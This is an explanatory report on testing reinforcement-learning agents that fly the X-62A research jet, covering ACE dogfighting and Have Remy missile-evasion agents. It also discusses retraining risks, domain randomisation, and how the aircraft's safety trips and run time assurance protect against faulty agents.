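Shield AI's engineers built the pilots' rule into the training. The company then tests an agent in detailed simulations and connects it to real aircraft hardware on the ground before it may fly under supervision. Before flight, an agent was expected to kill its opponent in more than 90% of the fights it began on the offensive and to die in fewer than 10% of those it began on the defensive. Engineers also measured how smoothly it controlled the aircraft, how efficiently it used g and how accurately it aimed. In flight, crews were to stop a fight if the aircraft went below 10,000 feet or came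 within 1,000 feet of another aircraft.

After the new version was loaded and flown, Shield AI saw "immediate improvements in precision and safety in subsequent test events". The company gives no figures for the improvement. It also does not say how long the change took, so the improvement may have come in a later test window, not on the next sortie.

If the team followed this procedure, the overly aggressive version had already passed the simulation and hardware checks. The kill rate could not reveal the problem, because an agent that rushes in and scores counts as a success. The pilots recognised the fault from their experience of real approaches. Once they described it, engineers could test every later version for it by measuring the closing speed at each distance.

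### How quickly new versions flew

Switching the X-62A from one finished agent to another took minutes, but changing an agent took longer. An AACO official told the Air Force Research Laboratory that the AACO team could update agents with flight data and fly them again "within hours". The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* describes nearly daily reprogramming during ACE, and Shield AI describes refining the program's agents from one sortie to the next. Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* reports that the ACE team sometimes changed flight-control software within a day.

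Engineers loaded new versions of the agents from laptops beside the aircraft, and sometimes uploaded them after take-off. Air & Space Forces Magazine and Defense News both report in-flight uploads but don't describe the checks that came before them. The team could have prepared and tested these versions before the flight, so the uploads don't show that the agents were unchecked.

Full training took far longer than any of these updates. Pope and colleagues took up to a month to train each of their three basic policies and up to a week to train the selector. Falco's training took five weeks. Search contrasts ACE's training, which can take years, with a newer type of network, which one team trained and flew within six months.

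A version that flew again within hours had therefore probably not learned from scratch. Engineers could have trained an existing network further, changed the hand-written rules that Shield AI combines with its networks, or switched to a version that was already finished. The risks differ because engineers can inspect a changed rule, and a finished version may have a test history, while a network that has just been trained further is not open to inspection and has no test history.

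Computing power speeds up some of the checks. Shield AI runs millions of simulated dogfights a day, so it can repeat a large set of tests in a few hours. The simulator still has to resemble the aircraft, so the X-62A's operators feed flight data back into it, according to KSL's *An AI-controlled fighter jet took the Air Force leader for a historic ride*. In the same article, Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, called everything before actual flight "guesswork".

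From late 2022, Johns Hopkins APL coordinated changes to the test points, control laws and onboard software, as well as the agents, for every ACE flight test. If an aircraft behaves differently after several changes, engineers have to work out which one was responsible. Two changes that each passed their own tests may also cause problems when combined.

### New faults after retraining

After retraining an agent, engineers can confirm that it passes a set of tests and that a known fault no longer appears in the situations they check, but they cannot rule out new faults. A network uses many of the same weights in different situations, so training that changes how it approaches a gun shot may also change how it recovers from a dive. Engineers can often trace such side effects through hand-written rules, but not through a network's weights.

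The agents of Pope and colleagues offer some evidence of how uneven improvement can be. The team tested each version in 300 simulated fights, 100 against each of three opponents. The five latest versions were:

| Version | Days of training | Wins minus losses | Losses at the hard deck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9a | 5 | 116 | 3 |
| 9b | 6 | 134 | 0 |
| 10 | not given | 91 | 3 |
| 11a | 3 | 119 | 0 |
| 11b | 4 | 126 | 3 |

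Version 11b, trained for one day longer than 11a, scored better overall but lost three fights by going below the hard deck, which 11a had never done. It also did slightly worse against one of the three opponents. Anyone choosing between the two by total score would have picked 11b despite these losses. The team's contest entry was version 9b, which had the best total score and no hard-deck losses.

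These counts are too small to prove that the extra day introduced a fault. If 11a and 11b were equally likely to go below the hard deck, 11b would have all three losses by chance one time in eight. 11a's zero losses in 300 fights are also compatible with a true rate of about 1%, the rate 11b showed. The table is evidence that a rising score can hide a change in a rare and dangerous behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that such a change took place.

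The versions also differed in training time and sometimes in reward, so comparing them does not show how much results vary when the same training is repeated. Neuroflight, the quadrotor controller, provides more direct evidence, because only a handful of its separately trained networks were fit to fly. One successful training run is therefore weak evidence that the next will produce an equally safe policy, even with the same reward and simulator.

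Faults can also arise when designers combine policies that work well separately. Pope and colleagues had trained each of their three basic policies to stay above the hard deck, but they added an altitude penalty to the selector's reward because switching between policies could take the aircraft too low. Version 10, without the penalty, and version 11b, with it, each lost three fights at the hard deck, so these tests do not show how much the penalty helped. They show that engineers need to test the whole agent again after changing or adding one policy.

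Even an unchanged network can behave differently on another computer. Pope and colleagues found that identical networks given identical inputs produced outputs that differed by about one part in a million on different graphics processors, probably because the processors round numbers differently. The agent issued 50 commands a second, and the differences grew enough to turn some wins into losses.

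The team responded by cutting observations to six decimal places and commands to two. The first version with this change applied it only to the selector, and its wins minus losses came to 98, down from 111 for the previous version. The drop could be chance, and the next two versions, 9a and 9b, which applied the change to every policy, scored higher. But a fix for one problem can affect performance elsewhere, so engineers need to repeat the full set of tests after each fix, on the same type of computer the aircraft carries.

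## Missile-evasion agents on the X-62A in 2025

The ACE agents had to outfly another aircraft. In 2025 the Test Pilot School and Skunk Works, Lockheed Martin's advanced development division, gave agents on the X-62A the narrower task of evading a missile. They called the project Have Remy, after the rat in the film *Ratatouille* who controls a chef's movements, according to Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026). The project aimed to develop a repeatable method for training agents in simple simulators and then moving them to a real jet.

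### From dozens of agents to at least five

James Wang, a flight test engineer, and Young Wu, a fighter pilot, described the project to Aerospace America. Lockheed Martin trained dozens of agents in simplified missile scenarios that varied at random. The best went on to medium-fidelity and then high-fidelity simulations. In the high-fidelity simulations, students from the school sat in a simulator cockpit and watched the manoeuvres they expected to experience in the air. At least five agents then flew the X-62A in about half a dozen flights in autumn 2025.

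The crew took off manually, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and started the run. The agent flew the real jet against a simulated missile until the jet evaded it, was hit, or exceeded a safety parameter. The crew then took control and either landed or set up another run. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports more than 100 test points, or about 17 per flight.

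None of the published accounts gives the number of runs that ended on a safety parameter. *Burning Down the Miracles*, Autonomy Global's report on a briefing by Skunk Works head OJ Sanchez, describes agents that pulled just under 6 g, at the aircraft's limit, and kept above minimum speeds without any pilot intervention. That is hard to reconcile with Wu's description, unless "intervention" excludes the takeover at the end of a run. What the team has published is consistent with either no exceedances or thirty, a difference that matters a great deal for agents flying this close to a limit.

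### Training on many slightly different aircraft

The agents trained with domain randomisation, which usually means drawing new values for uncertain properties before each simulated engagement. The accounts of Have Remy do not list the properties it varied, but *Reactive Aerobatic Flight via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a drone simulator that varied each drag coefficient by up to 50% either way and drew a delay of between 4 and 36 milliseconds. A policy trained this way cannot rely on one exact aircraft, because it is rewarded for its average performance across all the variants. Wang hoped that the real jet would fall somewhere among them.

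Some theory supports this hope. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) compares the policy with the best average over the variants with the best possible policy for the real system. At worst, the reward lost grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. A task 100 times longer loses only about ten times as much, so the loss per step shrinks. The policy does this by using its memory of recent events to work out which variant it is in.

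The proof assumes that the real system is among the variants and that the policy can get from any state to any other in a limited time, which is impossible once an aircraft has hit the ground. Chen and colleagues show that without the second assumption, the loss can grow in proportion to the length of the task, which is the worst possible case. The theorem helps explain why average performance carries over, but it does not guarantee anything about crashes.

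Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025), in *One Net to Rule Them All*, measured the effect on a small racing drone. They multiplied each property of the simulated drone, such as the strength of its motors, by a random number close to 1 (between 0.9 and 1.1 for 10% randomisation, for example). Each network then made three 12-second flights around a course of seven gates.

| Randomisation in training | Gates passed in simulation | Gates passed in the three real flights |
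|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 5, 5, 7 |
| 10% | 46 | 39, 39, 38 |
| 20% | 43 | 36, 35, 35 |
| 30% | 41 | 37, 37, 37 |

More randomisation narrowed the gap between simulation and flight but also made the drone slower. The networks had no memory, and adding past states or commands to their observations did not clearly improve performance in simulation. Memory may therefore matter less in practice than the theory suggests, at least on this course.

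The network trained without randomisation had the highest reward in simulation but failed in the air. Picking the highest-scoring agents, as Have Remy did, can therefore favour those that depend most on simulator errors. The later, higher-fidelity simulations reduce this risk, because an agent that exploits an error in a simple simulator should do worse in one without that error.

Choosing how much to randomise still involves guesswork. For their interceptor drone, van Hamersveld and colleagues used up to 30% randomisation because earlier projects had. They stopped developing policies once one had flown successfully, and they acknowledge that this much randomisation reduces performance and may not be necessary.

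Randomisation can also change which manoeuvre an agent learns. Suppose, with invented figures, that one manoeuvre evades the missile 95% of the time if the aircraft rolls briskly but only 45% of the time if it rolls sluggishly, while another works 75% of the time in either case. If both cases are equally common in training, the first manoeuvre averages 70% and the second 75%. The agent will therefore tend to learn the second, although a pilot who knew that the aircraft rolls briskly would choose the first.

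This can make an unfamiliar manoeuvre score higher, although training does not favour strangeness itself. Search contrasts reinforcement learning with imitation learning, in which an agent copies human behaviour and is therefore often easier to interpret. An agent trained only on pilots' missile evasions would be unlikely to fly a manoeuvre that pilots avoid, but it would also have little chance of finding one better than theirs.

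### Turning left from a right bank

Wu said the agents mostly flew as expected, for example by rolling 180 degrees and pulling, or by weaving, but sometimes did something he did not recognise as a traditional evasion technique. Wang, who called one flight "extremely nauseating", recalled an agent that turned left by banking right and pushing. The crew floated out of their seats in a wide outside turn that became a dive.

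Pushing reverses the direction of lift, so that it acts towards the aircraft's belly instead of its back. In a right bank the belly faces down and to the left, and the flight path bends that way. The turning equations show how strong the effect can be. Wang gave no speed, bank angle or load factor, so the numbers here are an illustration, not flight data. At 200 metres per second, with the nose level, 60 degrees of right bank and a load factor of −2:

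heading rate = 9.81 × (−2) × 0.866 / 200 = −0.085 radians per second, or 4.9 degrees per second to the left

pitch rate = (9.81 / 200) × (−2 × 0.5 − 1) = −0.098 radians per second, or 5.6 degrees per second nose-down

Two more conventional turns make useful comparisons:

| Bank | Load factor | Turn to the left (degrees per second) | Nose drops (degrees per second) | Crew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60° left | +2 | 4.9 | 0 | pressed into seats |
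| 60° right | −2 | 4.9 | 5.6 | hanging from straps |
| 120° left | +2 | 4.9 | 5.6 | pressed into seats |

An aircraft that pushes while banked less than 90 degrees must dive as it turns, because lift and gravity both bend its flight path downwards. If the agent held this bank and load factor for five seconds at constant speed, the aircraft would turn about 25 degrees left, end up about 28 degrees nose-down and descend about 240 metres.

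A pilot who wanted the same path would roll 120 degrees left and pull. From wings level, the push needs only 60 degrees of roll, so at an assumed roll rate of 120 degrees per second it starts half a second sooner. A missile flying at 1,000 metres per second covers 500 metres in that time. But if the agent only needed to turn left, banking 60 degrees left and pulling would have been just as quick. The push saves time only if the dive is also useful or if the aircraft is already banked right, perhaps in the middle of a weave.

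A dive may well be as useful as a turn against a missile. Niu, Zhou and Xiong (2025), in *Learning-Based Multi-Stage Strategy for a Fixed-Wing Aircraft to Evade a Missile*, simulated an F-16 against missiles that steer by a common rule:

missile's sideways acceleration = N × closing speed × rotation rate of the line of sight

The line of sight runs from the missile to the aircraft, and N is a constant between 3 and 5. Suppose N is 4, the closing speed is 1,000 metres per second and the missile can pull 45 g. The missile can keep up with a line of sight that rotates at up to 0.11 radians per second (6.3 degrees per second). To exceed this rate from 1 kilometre away, the aircraft has to move across the line of sight at 110 metres per second. From 8 kilometres away, it would need to move at 880 metres per second, more than twice the speed of sound. A hard manoeuvre therefore works best when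 the missile is close, and it has to be timed to within a fraction of a second. Moving down across the line of sight can work as well as moving sideways.

### Error, discovery or missing preference

Niu and colleagues rewarded their close-range policy for a particular style of manoeuvre. At each step, it could receive up to 0.5 for banking 85 degrees to a prescribed side, up to 0.5 for keeping the nose level and up to 0.6 for making the line of sight rotate. A 28-degree dive would reduce the level-nose reward by more than nine tenths. They wanted level turns so that the policy would also work at low altitude. With separate policies for longer distances, the simulated F-16 escaped 80.89% of the missiles. Lockheed Martin has not published Have Remy's reward, so it is unclear whether the agent that pushed had any incentive to avoid negative g.

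The push might have been an error, a discovery or a preference not written into the reward. Engineers could first run the same agent in the simulator from the state recorded in flight. If the agent pulled there, or the simulated aircraft followed a different path, the sim-to-real gap would be a likely cause. If it pushed and the paths matched, the agent was behaving as it had in training. Training could still have produced a poor manoeuvre, so engineers would also need to check whether pushing helped.

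To find out, they could simulate thousands of engagements from similar starting states, running each once with the push and once with a conventional turn. Some of the missiles should differ from those in training. The push would count as a discovery if the aircraft escaped clearly more often with it than with the turn, and as an error if the aircraft escaped less often, even though the agent had carried it out perfectly.

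Retraining could test whether the agents push only because the designers left out a preference for crew comfort. The engineers could add a small penalty for negative load factor and train several new agents, since a single training run might differ by chance. If the push disappeared and the agents escaped as often as before, the omission would explain it. If they escaped less often, the push had been helping them escape, and pilots would have to decide whether that was worth the discomfort.

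The team has not published any of these comparisons. A missing preference seems the most likely explanation, because the aircraft did turn left and the participants were satisfied with how the agents transferred to flight. However, Wang could only infer from the aircraft's motion that the agent was "trying" to turn left. If the agent was responding mainly to the missile's height, the dive may have been the main manoeuvre and the turn a side effect.

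The preference also depends on the aircraft. Sanchez expects the work to carry over to uncrewed aircraft, according to Autonomy Global. Those aircraft would not need a penalty for crew discomfort, although their airframes would still have a limit on negative load.

An unfamiliar manoeuvre is not necessarily more dangerous than a familiar one. Rolling 180 degrees and pulling was among the behaviours Wu expected. If an agent did this at 200 metres per second and held 6 g until the aircraft was level in the opposite direction, the aircraft would lose about 1,370 metres in 11 seconds. It would lose far less height in the five-second push, though it would lose further height while recovering. Either manoeuvre could be safe at high altitude but fatal near the ground.

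Unfamiliar manoeuvres are harder for the safety pilot to judge. A pilot can anticipate the next few seconds of a roll and pull more easily than those of a turn that begins with a bank the wrong way.

### Updates within hours and the evidence for transfer

Lockheed Martin reports that training took hours and covered billions of missions simulated on an engine called Supermassive. Lockheed's engineers could recreate an agent's flight behaviour in simulation, then develop, debug and test an update within hours. Autonomy Global reports that the team updated the software almost overnight after each batch of flights and flew again the next day.

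According to The Aviationist, the company's statement does not make clear whether the team flew and retrained repeatedly or only once. Autonomy Global's account suggests repetition, but with six flights the team could have retrained between flights at most five times, and fewer if it updated the agents after batches of flights. None of the accounts describes what an update changed or whether one removed the push. Setting up the system takes much longer than updating an agent. For intercept flights on the X-62A in April 2026, integrating and ground-testing Supermassive took three months, according to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026).

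Wang, Wu and Matthew Beard of Lockheed Martin told Aerospace America that their method had let the agents move from simulation to real flight. They were not trying to show that the agents could dodge every missile, and in some scenarios escape was impossible. Lockheed Martin calls the transfer "robust" and mentions algorithms that monitor how closely an agent's flight matches its simulated performance, but it gives no results from them. Ferede and colleagues repeated each drone flight in simulation from the same starting conditions and published both scores. Similar figures for Have Remy would show how much performance the agents lost in the real jet, and whether all five transferred equally well.

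The flights also tested only part of the sim-to-real gap. The aircraft was real, but a computer still simulated the missile and the warning of its approach. If the missile model contained an error, the agents could have learned to exploit it in training and kept exploiting it in flight, and the results would have looked like successful transfer.

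## The X-62A's safety trips and the hazards of relying on them

Agents that dive unexpectedly or pull close to the aircraft's limits could fly on the X-62A because it already had a way to take control from a failing controller. The Test Pilot School had used the jet to test flight-control designs for more than two decades before anyone installed a learned agent in it. The Air Current reports that the jet's safety trips, which date from the late 1990s, monitor more than 200 limits. In 2022 engineers gave the aircraft new computers that could run agents, but they did not change the safety trips.

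When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and hands it to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot and a safety pilot in ACE, said that after a trip "things still look like they're going bad initially" and then slowly get better.

The aircraft can survive losing its experimental controller because it keeps its original F-16 flight control computer. The test system runs alongside that computer, according to Calspan's *X-62A Completes First Successful VSS Flight* (2022). The aircraft's own safety systems, which Calspan did not modify, can disengage the test system if they detect unsafe commands. The safety pilot can also disengage it.

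Gray told The Air Current that every test with the agents was "low risk", a flight-test category for tests no more dangerous than ordinary F-16 flying. Colonel Valpiani, the school's commandant, went further in Prince's *The AI Test Force*, saying that immature software could perform poorly on the X-62A without ever really putting the aircraft or crew at risk. Both statements are judgements about how well the protections should work, not measured accident rates.

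### A smaller envelope inside the F-16's own

The trips' limits form a smaller flight envelope inside the F-16's own. Hobbs and colleagues list other quantities that such a system may monitor besides angle of attack, airspeed, roll rate and load factor. These include roll angle, sideslip (how far the nose points to one side of the oncoming air), and the angles and movement rates of the control surfaces.

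The gap between the two envelopes has to cover any overshoot while the system reacts. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent is raising the load factor by 10 g per second and a trip takes 0.2 seconds to reverse the trend, so the load factor overshoots by 2 g. A trip set at 6 g would let the aircraft reach 8 g, which is within the 9 g the F-16 can take, but a trip set at 9 g would let it reach 11 g, which may damage it.

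Height works the same way, but the margins are much larger. An aircraft in a dive goes on descending during the delay before recovery starts, and then descends further while its flight path curves back to level:

height lost = speed × sin(dive angle) × delay + (speed² / net acceleration) × (1 − cos(dive angle))

At 250 metres per second in a 30-degree dive, the aircraft descends at 125 metres per second, so it loses 125 metres during a one-second delay before the pull-out. If the net acceleration bending the flight path upwards, after accounting for gravity, is 4 g, which takes a load factor of about 5, the path follows a circle with a radius of about 1,590 metres and the aircraft loses about another 210 metres. A limit meant to keep this aircraft above a certain height must therefore act about 340 metres above that height.

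Steeper dives need far more room:

| Dive angle | Lost in a one-second delay (metres) | Lost in the pull-out (metres) | Total (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 125 | 213 | 338 |
| 45° | 177 | 467 | 643 |
| 60° | 217 | 796 | 1,013 |
| 90° | 250 | 1,593 | 1,843 |

These figures assume constant speed and an upright aircraft. An inverted aircraft has to roll upright first, which takes another 1.5 seconds at 120 degrees per second.

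A fixed minimum height must be high enough for the steepest dive the agent might fly, so it will often interrupt shallow dives that were safe. A limit that varies with speed and dive angle wastes less airspace but depends on a calculation that could be wrong. Hobbs and colleagues left open how large such buffers should be, because each unnecessary trip ends a test early and may require another flight to repeat it.

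### Protection from the ground and other aircraft

The examples that Hobbs and colleagues list include neither height above the ground nor distance from another aircraft. The full set of 200 limits may cover these, but their plan had a separate system handle collisions and airspace boundaries. An agent could fly an F-16 into a hillside without exceeding any limit on airspeed, load factor or angle of attack.

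ACE used software rules and stop criteria for these dangers. Johns Hopkins APL built a framework called ADOM that connects every team's agents to the aircraft. It includes training rules, safety protocols and communication links that showed the pilots and the ground team what was happening. According to The Debrief, the norms for the agents covered avoiding the ground and other aircraft, as well as the rules of combat. APL describes monitoring these rules in software before Secretary Kendall's flight, but it does not say whether a violation in the air would have blocked the agent's command, warned the crew or only been logged. A warning is much weaker protection than an automatic block because the crew must still react in time.

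The stop criteria that Shield AI describes, a floor of 10,000 feet and a separation of 1,000 feet, leave very different amounts of time to react. The desert at Edwards Air Force Base is about 700 metres above sea level, so if the crews measured the floor from sea level, it was about 2,350 metres above the ground. In the extreme case of an aircraft crossing the floor in a vertical dive at 250 metres per second, the dive would end about 500 metres above the desert if recovery began within a second. Recovery that began after three seconds would use up almost all of that 500 metres.

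The 1,000-foot separation limit leaves too little time to avoid a collision in a head-on pass. At a closing speed of 1,200 miles per hour, two aircraft cover that distance in 0.57 seconds. An aircraft that began a 4 g turn at that instant would have moved about six metres sideways when they met, less than its own wingspan. So the crews could not have relied on the limit to prevent a head-on collision. They needed passes that would miss by a safe distance from the start, and an agent that kept to them. The limit is more useful when one aircraft drifts towards another from behind, because a closing speed of 50 feet per second leaves 20 seconds to react.

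Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes the school's later Have Holidays project, which in April 2026 tested "enhanced safety rules" meant to stop an autonomous aircraft from violating limits set by its users. The project also put an outside company's agent on the X-62A. Kohler does not report how often the rules took effect, or whether they ever failed.

### The argument for changing the agent freely

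An official told the Air Force Research Laboratory that the design of the safety trips let the AACO team fly changed agents again within hours.

The case for flying a changed agent without clearing the aircraft again rests on five premises:

1. The safety system is independent of the agent, so a fault in the agent cannot disable it.
2. The safety system stays the same when the agent changes.
3. It monitors the right quantities, meaning those that reveal each serious danger.
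4. It acts in time.
5. A safe recovery is available whenever it acts.

If all five premises hold, the aircraft will return safely however badly the agent flies. Engineers can then clear the aircraft and its safety system for flight once, and change the agent as often as they want. If any premise fails for a particular hazard, the agent's behaviour again affects whether the aircraft is safe from that hazard.

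Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap*, worked out how a similar argument might satisfy MIL-HDBK-516C, the handbook of airworthiness criteria for US military aircraft. Ordinarily, the reasoning behind the handbook runs:

verified controller + verified aircraft → safe aircraft

With run time assurance it becomes:

fewer verified properties of the controller + verified safety system + verified aircraft → safe aircraft

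Engineers can then base the safety argument on a smaller system that they can analyse, rather than on the network, which nobody can check in every situation. Rowanhill and colleagues went through the handbook's sections on system safety and computer systems and found two criteria that a complex network could hardly meet by itself. One of them, criterion 15.2.3, requires a plan for verifying every function of the computer system. They concluded that an argument based on the safety system could support this criterion without any special limitation.

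Criterion 14.3.3 requires engineers to evaluate the software for any contribution to hazardous events. They can rely on the safety system to meet this criterion only for the hazards that its constraints prevent. A retrained agent could still exhaust the crew, for example, even if the safety system keeps the aircraft inside its airspace. Engineers therefore have to justify the freedom to change an agent separately for each hazard.

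Rowanhill and colleagues also want considerable evidence for each constraint: a specification that experts have reviewed and an authority has signed off, checked models of the aircraft and of disturbances such as wind, known delays, a reviewed mathematical derivation, and tests of extreme cases. If several constraints apply at once, engineers must show that one command can satisfy all of them, since an aircraft might have to turn left to avoid another aircraft and right to stay inside its airspace.

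The study by Rowanhill and colleagues is limited as evidence about the X-62A in two ways. It concerns an abstract design, not a particular aircraft, and it deals with a filter that adjusts the network's commands, whereas the safety trips switch to a backup. Rowanhill and colleagues think their approach could also work for a switching system, but with very different arguments. Their definition of a safe command covers only the period when the network and filter have uninterrupted control. A trip ends that period, and what happens next depends on the safety pilot.

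### Have Leash: a hazard analysis of a hypothetical flight

Hobbs and colleagues looked for ways such protections could fail in a hypothetical flight test they named Have Leash. Their analysis can therefore identify weaknesses but cannot show how often they occur. Its tables of requirements were also unfinished.

The plan was for a neural network to fly a wingman aircraft into formation with a crewed lead aircraft. There were two automatic layers of protection: a filter that guarded against collisions and airspace violations, and the aircraft's own trips, which could disconnect both the network and the filter. Singletary and colleagues flew a filter of this general kind on the X-62A in September 2024, with human pilots supplying the commands. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* applied one in simulation to a network that was flying towards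 another aircraft.

The analysis used Systems Theoretic Process Analysis. Engineers first list the accidents they want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them, such as losing control or coming too close to another aircraft. They then draw a diagram of every controller, human or automatic, and the commands and information that pass between them. For each signal, they ask what would happen if it were missing, wrong for the situation, too early or too late, or if it lasted too long or too briefly. They then trace possible causes and write requirements to prevent them. The method suits this problem because an accident can happen even when no part is broken, for example when two systems that both work correctly use different units.

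Four of the unsafe actions in the analysis show the range of problems:

| Unsafe action | Possible cause | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The network commands a manoeuvre that would break a limit | Its training ignored the limit | Penalise violations in training, train with the protection on, or both |
| The filter sends an unsafe command | It has the wrong position for one of the aircraft | Compare inputs with recent values and the aircraft's limits, and alert the pilot if they are unreasonable |
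| The filter's command arrives too late | The calculation takes too long | Finish within part of the time allotted to each step |
| The trip system does not switch to the pilot at a limit | The trip system has a fault | Tell the pilot about faults and switch to pilot control by default |

### Where the premises are weakest

It is hard to make the safety systems independent of the network. In the Have Leash diagram, the network, the filter, the trips and the crew's displays all receive the same data on the aircraft's position and motion. Before any detailed analysis, Hobbs and colleagues list 14 conditions that could lead to hazards, including loss of GPS, lost data and failed sensors. A GPS failure could cause the aircraft to drift towards the lead aircraft under the network's control and also prevent the filter from detecting the drift.

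Such shared causes can remove most of the benefit of a second layer. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each of two layers fails on one demand in 1,000. If the failures are unrelated, both layers fail together on one demand in a million. If a sensor fault disables both on one demand in 10,000, they fail together about a hundred times as often, however well engineers built each layer.

Bad sensor data has destroyed a research aircraft with no learned agent on board. The Flight Test Safety Committee's *Flight Test Safety Fact 24 07* (2024) recounts the loss of an X-31 on 19 January 1995. An airspeed probe froze, the flight control laws received the wrong airspeed, and the aircraft went out of control. The pilot ejected. A safety system that relied on the same probe would also have received the wrong airspeed.

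Have Leash relied on the pilots to check their instruments against what they saw through the canopy. This is one reason the plan called for the wingman to stay no higher than the lead at close range, where the safety pilot could see the other aircraft. Looking outside helps pilots locate another aircraft in daylight and clear weather, the only conditions in which Have Leash would have flown, but it does not help them much in spotting a wrong angle-of-attack reading.

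The pilot's means of taking over can also be a weak point. In the Have Leash diagram, the pilot's request for control goes through the trip system, which then tells a selector to use the pilot's commands. A fault in the trip system could therefore block both the automatic trip and the pilot's takeover. For this reason, the requirements call for the system to switch to the pilot by default if it fails, and for the pilot's commands to reach the selector by two to four separate paths. Kohler describes the X-62A's safety pilots as able to disengage the agent independently, so the real aircraft may not share this weakness.

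The safety trips stayed the same during ACE, but the agents, control laws and other onboard software changed. APL also refined its framework, the layer that held the training rules, throughout the flight tests. Hobbs and colleagues give an example of an error that such changes could cause. If the filter outputs a speed of 400 feet per second and the next program reads the number as knots, the commanded speed will be 675 feet per second. Every connection between programs therefore needs rechecking when the software on either side changes.

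The aircraft may also be modified while its safety monitor stays the same. In April 2026 the X-62A carried an infrared sensor pod, and the next upgrade will add a new radar. Engineers have to make sure that limits from an earlier configuration still suit the aircraft's weight, drag and balance. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA begins upgrade program, expanding boundaries in flight testing of autonomy* cites 30 years of demonstrated onboard protection. That record is good evidence for the basic mechanism, but for most of those years the experimental controllers were not learned agents. Learned agents may reach combinations of limits that earlier controllers rarely reached.

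Some dangers are hard to express as a limit. Flying briefly through the lead aircraft's jet wash, the turbulent air behind it, may be harmless, but staying there could cause a loss of control. Hobbs and colleagues handled this with "soft" constraints. The network would be penalised in training for breaking them, but neither the filter nor the trips would enforce them in flight, and the safety pilot would have to decide when to step in. Protection from these dangers therefore depends on what the network learned, which changes with retraining.

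The safety trips also only partly protect the crew's condition. A limit on load factor prevents the worst forces, but Hobbs and colleagues point out that a controller can stay within safe boundaries and still put the pilot under physical stress. On the X-62A, for example, a nauseating missile-evasion flight made the crew's job harder. Under the analysis, pilots must check their health before flight and end the test early if they suspect impairment, which leaves the decision to the person whose judgement may be impaired.

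A correct command from the safety system may arrive too late to help if the system and the aircraft run on different clocks or a calculation overruns. Noisy sensor readings may also trip the system when the aircraft is close to a limit but has not crossed it. Engineers can reduce these false alarms by making the system wait for several readings in a row, but waiting uses up the safety margin. Hobbs and colleagues called for defining acceptable rates of missed dangers and false alarms, but did not set any.

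Whether a pilot can recover after a trip depends most on where the aircraft is when the trip happens. Disconnecting the agent does not move the aircraft away from the lead. One soft constraint limited the closing speed to 10 feet per second when the aircraft were between 100 and 300 feet apart. At 100 feet, that leaves ten seconds before a collision, enough for a pilot to take over and turn away. An agent closing at 100 feet per second would leave one second, too little for a realistic chance of recovery even if the trip worked perfectly.

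A filter also needs to be switched on while the aircraft can still recover. If the aircraft is already too close to the lead aircraft or to the edge of its airspace, the filter might have no safe command to choose. Hobbs and colleagues therefore wanted the crew's controls to check the starting position before each test. They also required the filter to work in every condition the trips allow. Otherwise an agent could fly at an angle of attack too high for the filter but too low to trigger a trip, and would then have no reliable protection from collisions.

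The safety trips guard well against an agent that pulls too hard, flies too slowly or moves the controls too violently, because the aircraft can measure those things directly and the F-16's own controls provide a proven fallback. The argument for retraining agents freely is strong for these dangers when the aircraft is high and well clear of others, but much weaker for collisions, flight near the ground and effects on the crew.

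### How retraining can increase the number of demands

Even where all five premises hold almost perfectly, the agent affects the risk because it determines how often the safety system has to act. Suppose the system fails on one demand in 1,000. With an agent that causes one demand in every 100 flights, it would fail once in 100,000 flights. If a retrained version of the agent causes ten demands per flight, the same system would fail about once in 100 flights, a thousand times as often.

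Training with the safety system switched on can produce such an agent. If the system corrects every dangerous command, the agent can earn the same reward for a dangerous command as for a safe one, so it may never learn to avoid the danger itself. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, tested whether this happens.

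The researchers trained 880 agents on three simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, and docking one spacecraft with another in two and in three dimensions. In an ablation study, which removes or changes one part of a system at a time to see what difference it makes, they varied the type of safety system, the training algorithm and what the agent learned from an intervention. Some agents trained without protection, some with protection but no penalty for triggering it, and some with protection and a small penalty each time it acted. Others learned from the corrected command as if it had been their own. For each combination, the researchers trained ten agents from different random starting points, then tested each one 100 times with the protection on and 100 times with it off.

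An agent that does well with protection and badly without it has come to depend on it. These are the average success rates for one widely used training algorithm, called PPO, with a safety system that switches to a backup controller:

| Task | Penalty for triggering the protection | Success with protection on | Success with protection off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
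| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Hamilton and colleagues found that agents sometimes become dependent on the protection. In the clearest case, two-dimensional docking without a penalty, the success rate fell by 58 percentage points when the protection was turned off. With the penalty, it fell by 27 points. In three dimensions, agents with a penalty did equally well with the protection on or off, while those without one did poorly even with it on.

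The averages also obscure differences between agents trained the same way. Some became dependent and others did not, although only their random starting points differed. A team that retrains an agent every night uses a new random starting point each time, so testing one version for dependence gives weak evidence about the next.

The type of protection also mattered. The switching system in the table decided whether to act by simulating its backup controller's path at each step. Hamilton and colleagues had better results with one that used a safe region calculated in advance. Agents trained with it performed consistently and did not rely on it. Filters held agents back from the limits earlier than switching systems did, and the researchers think this gave the agents less varied experience to learn from.

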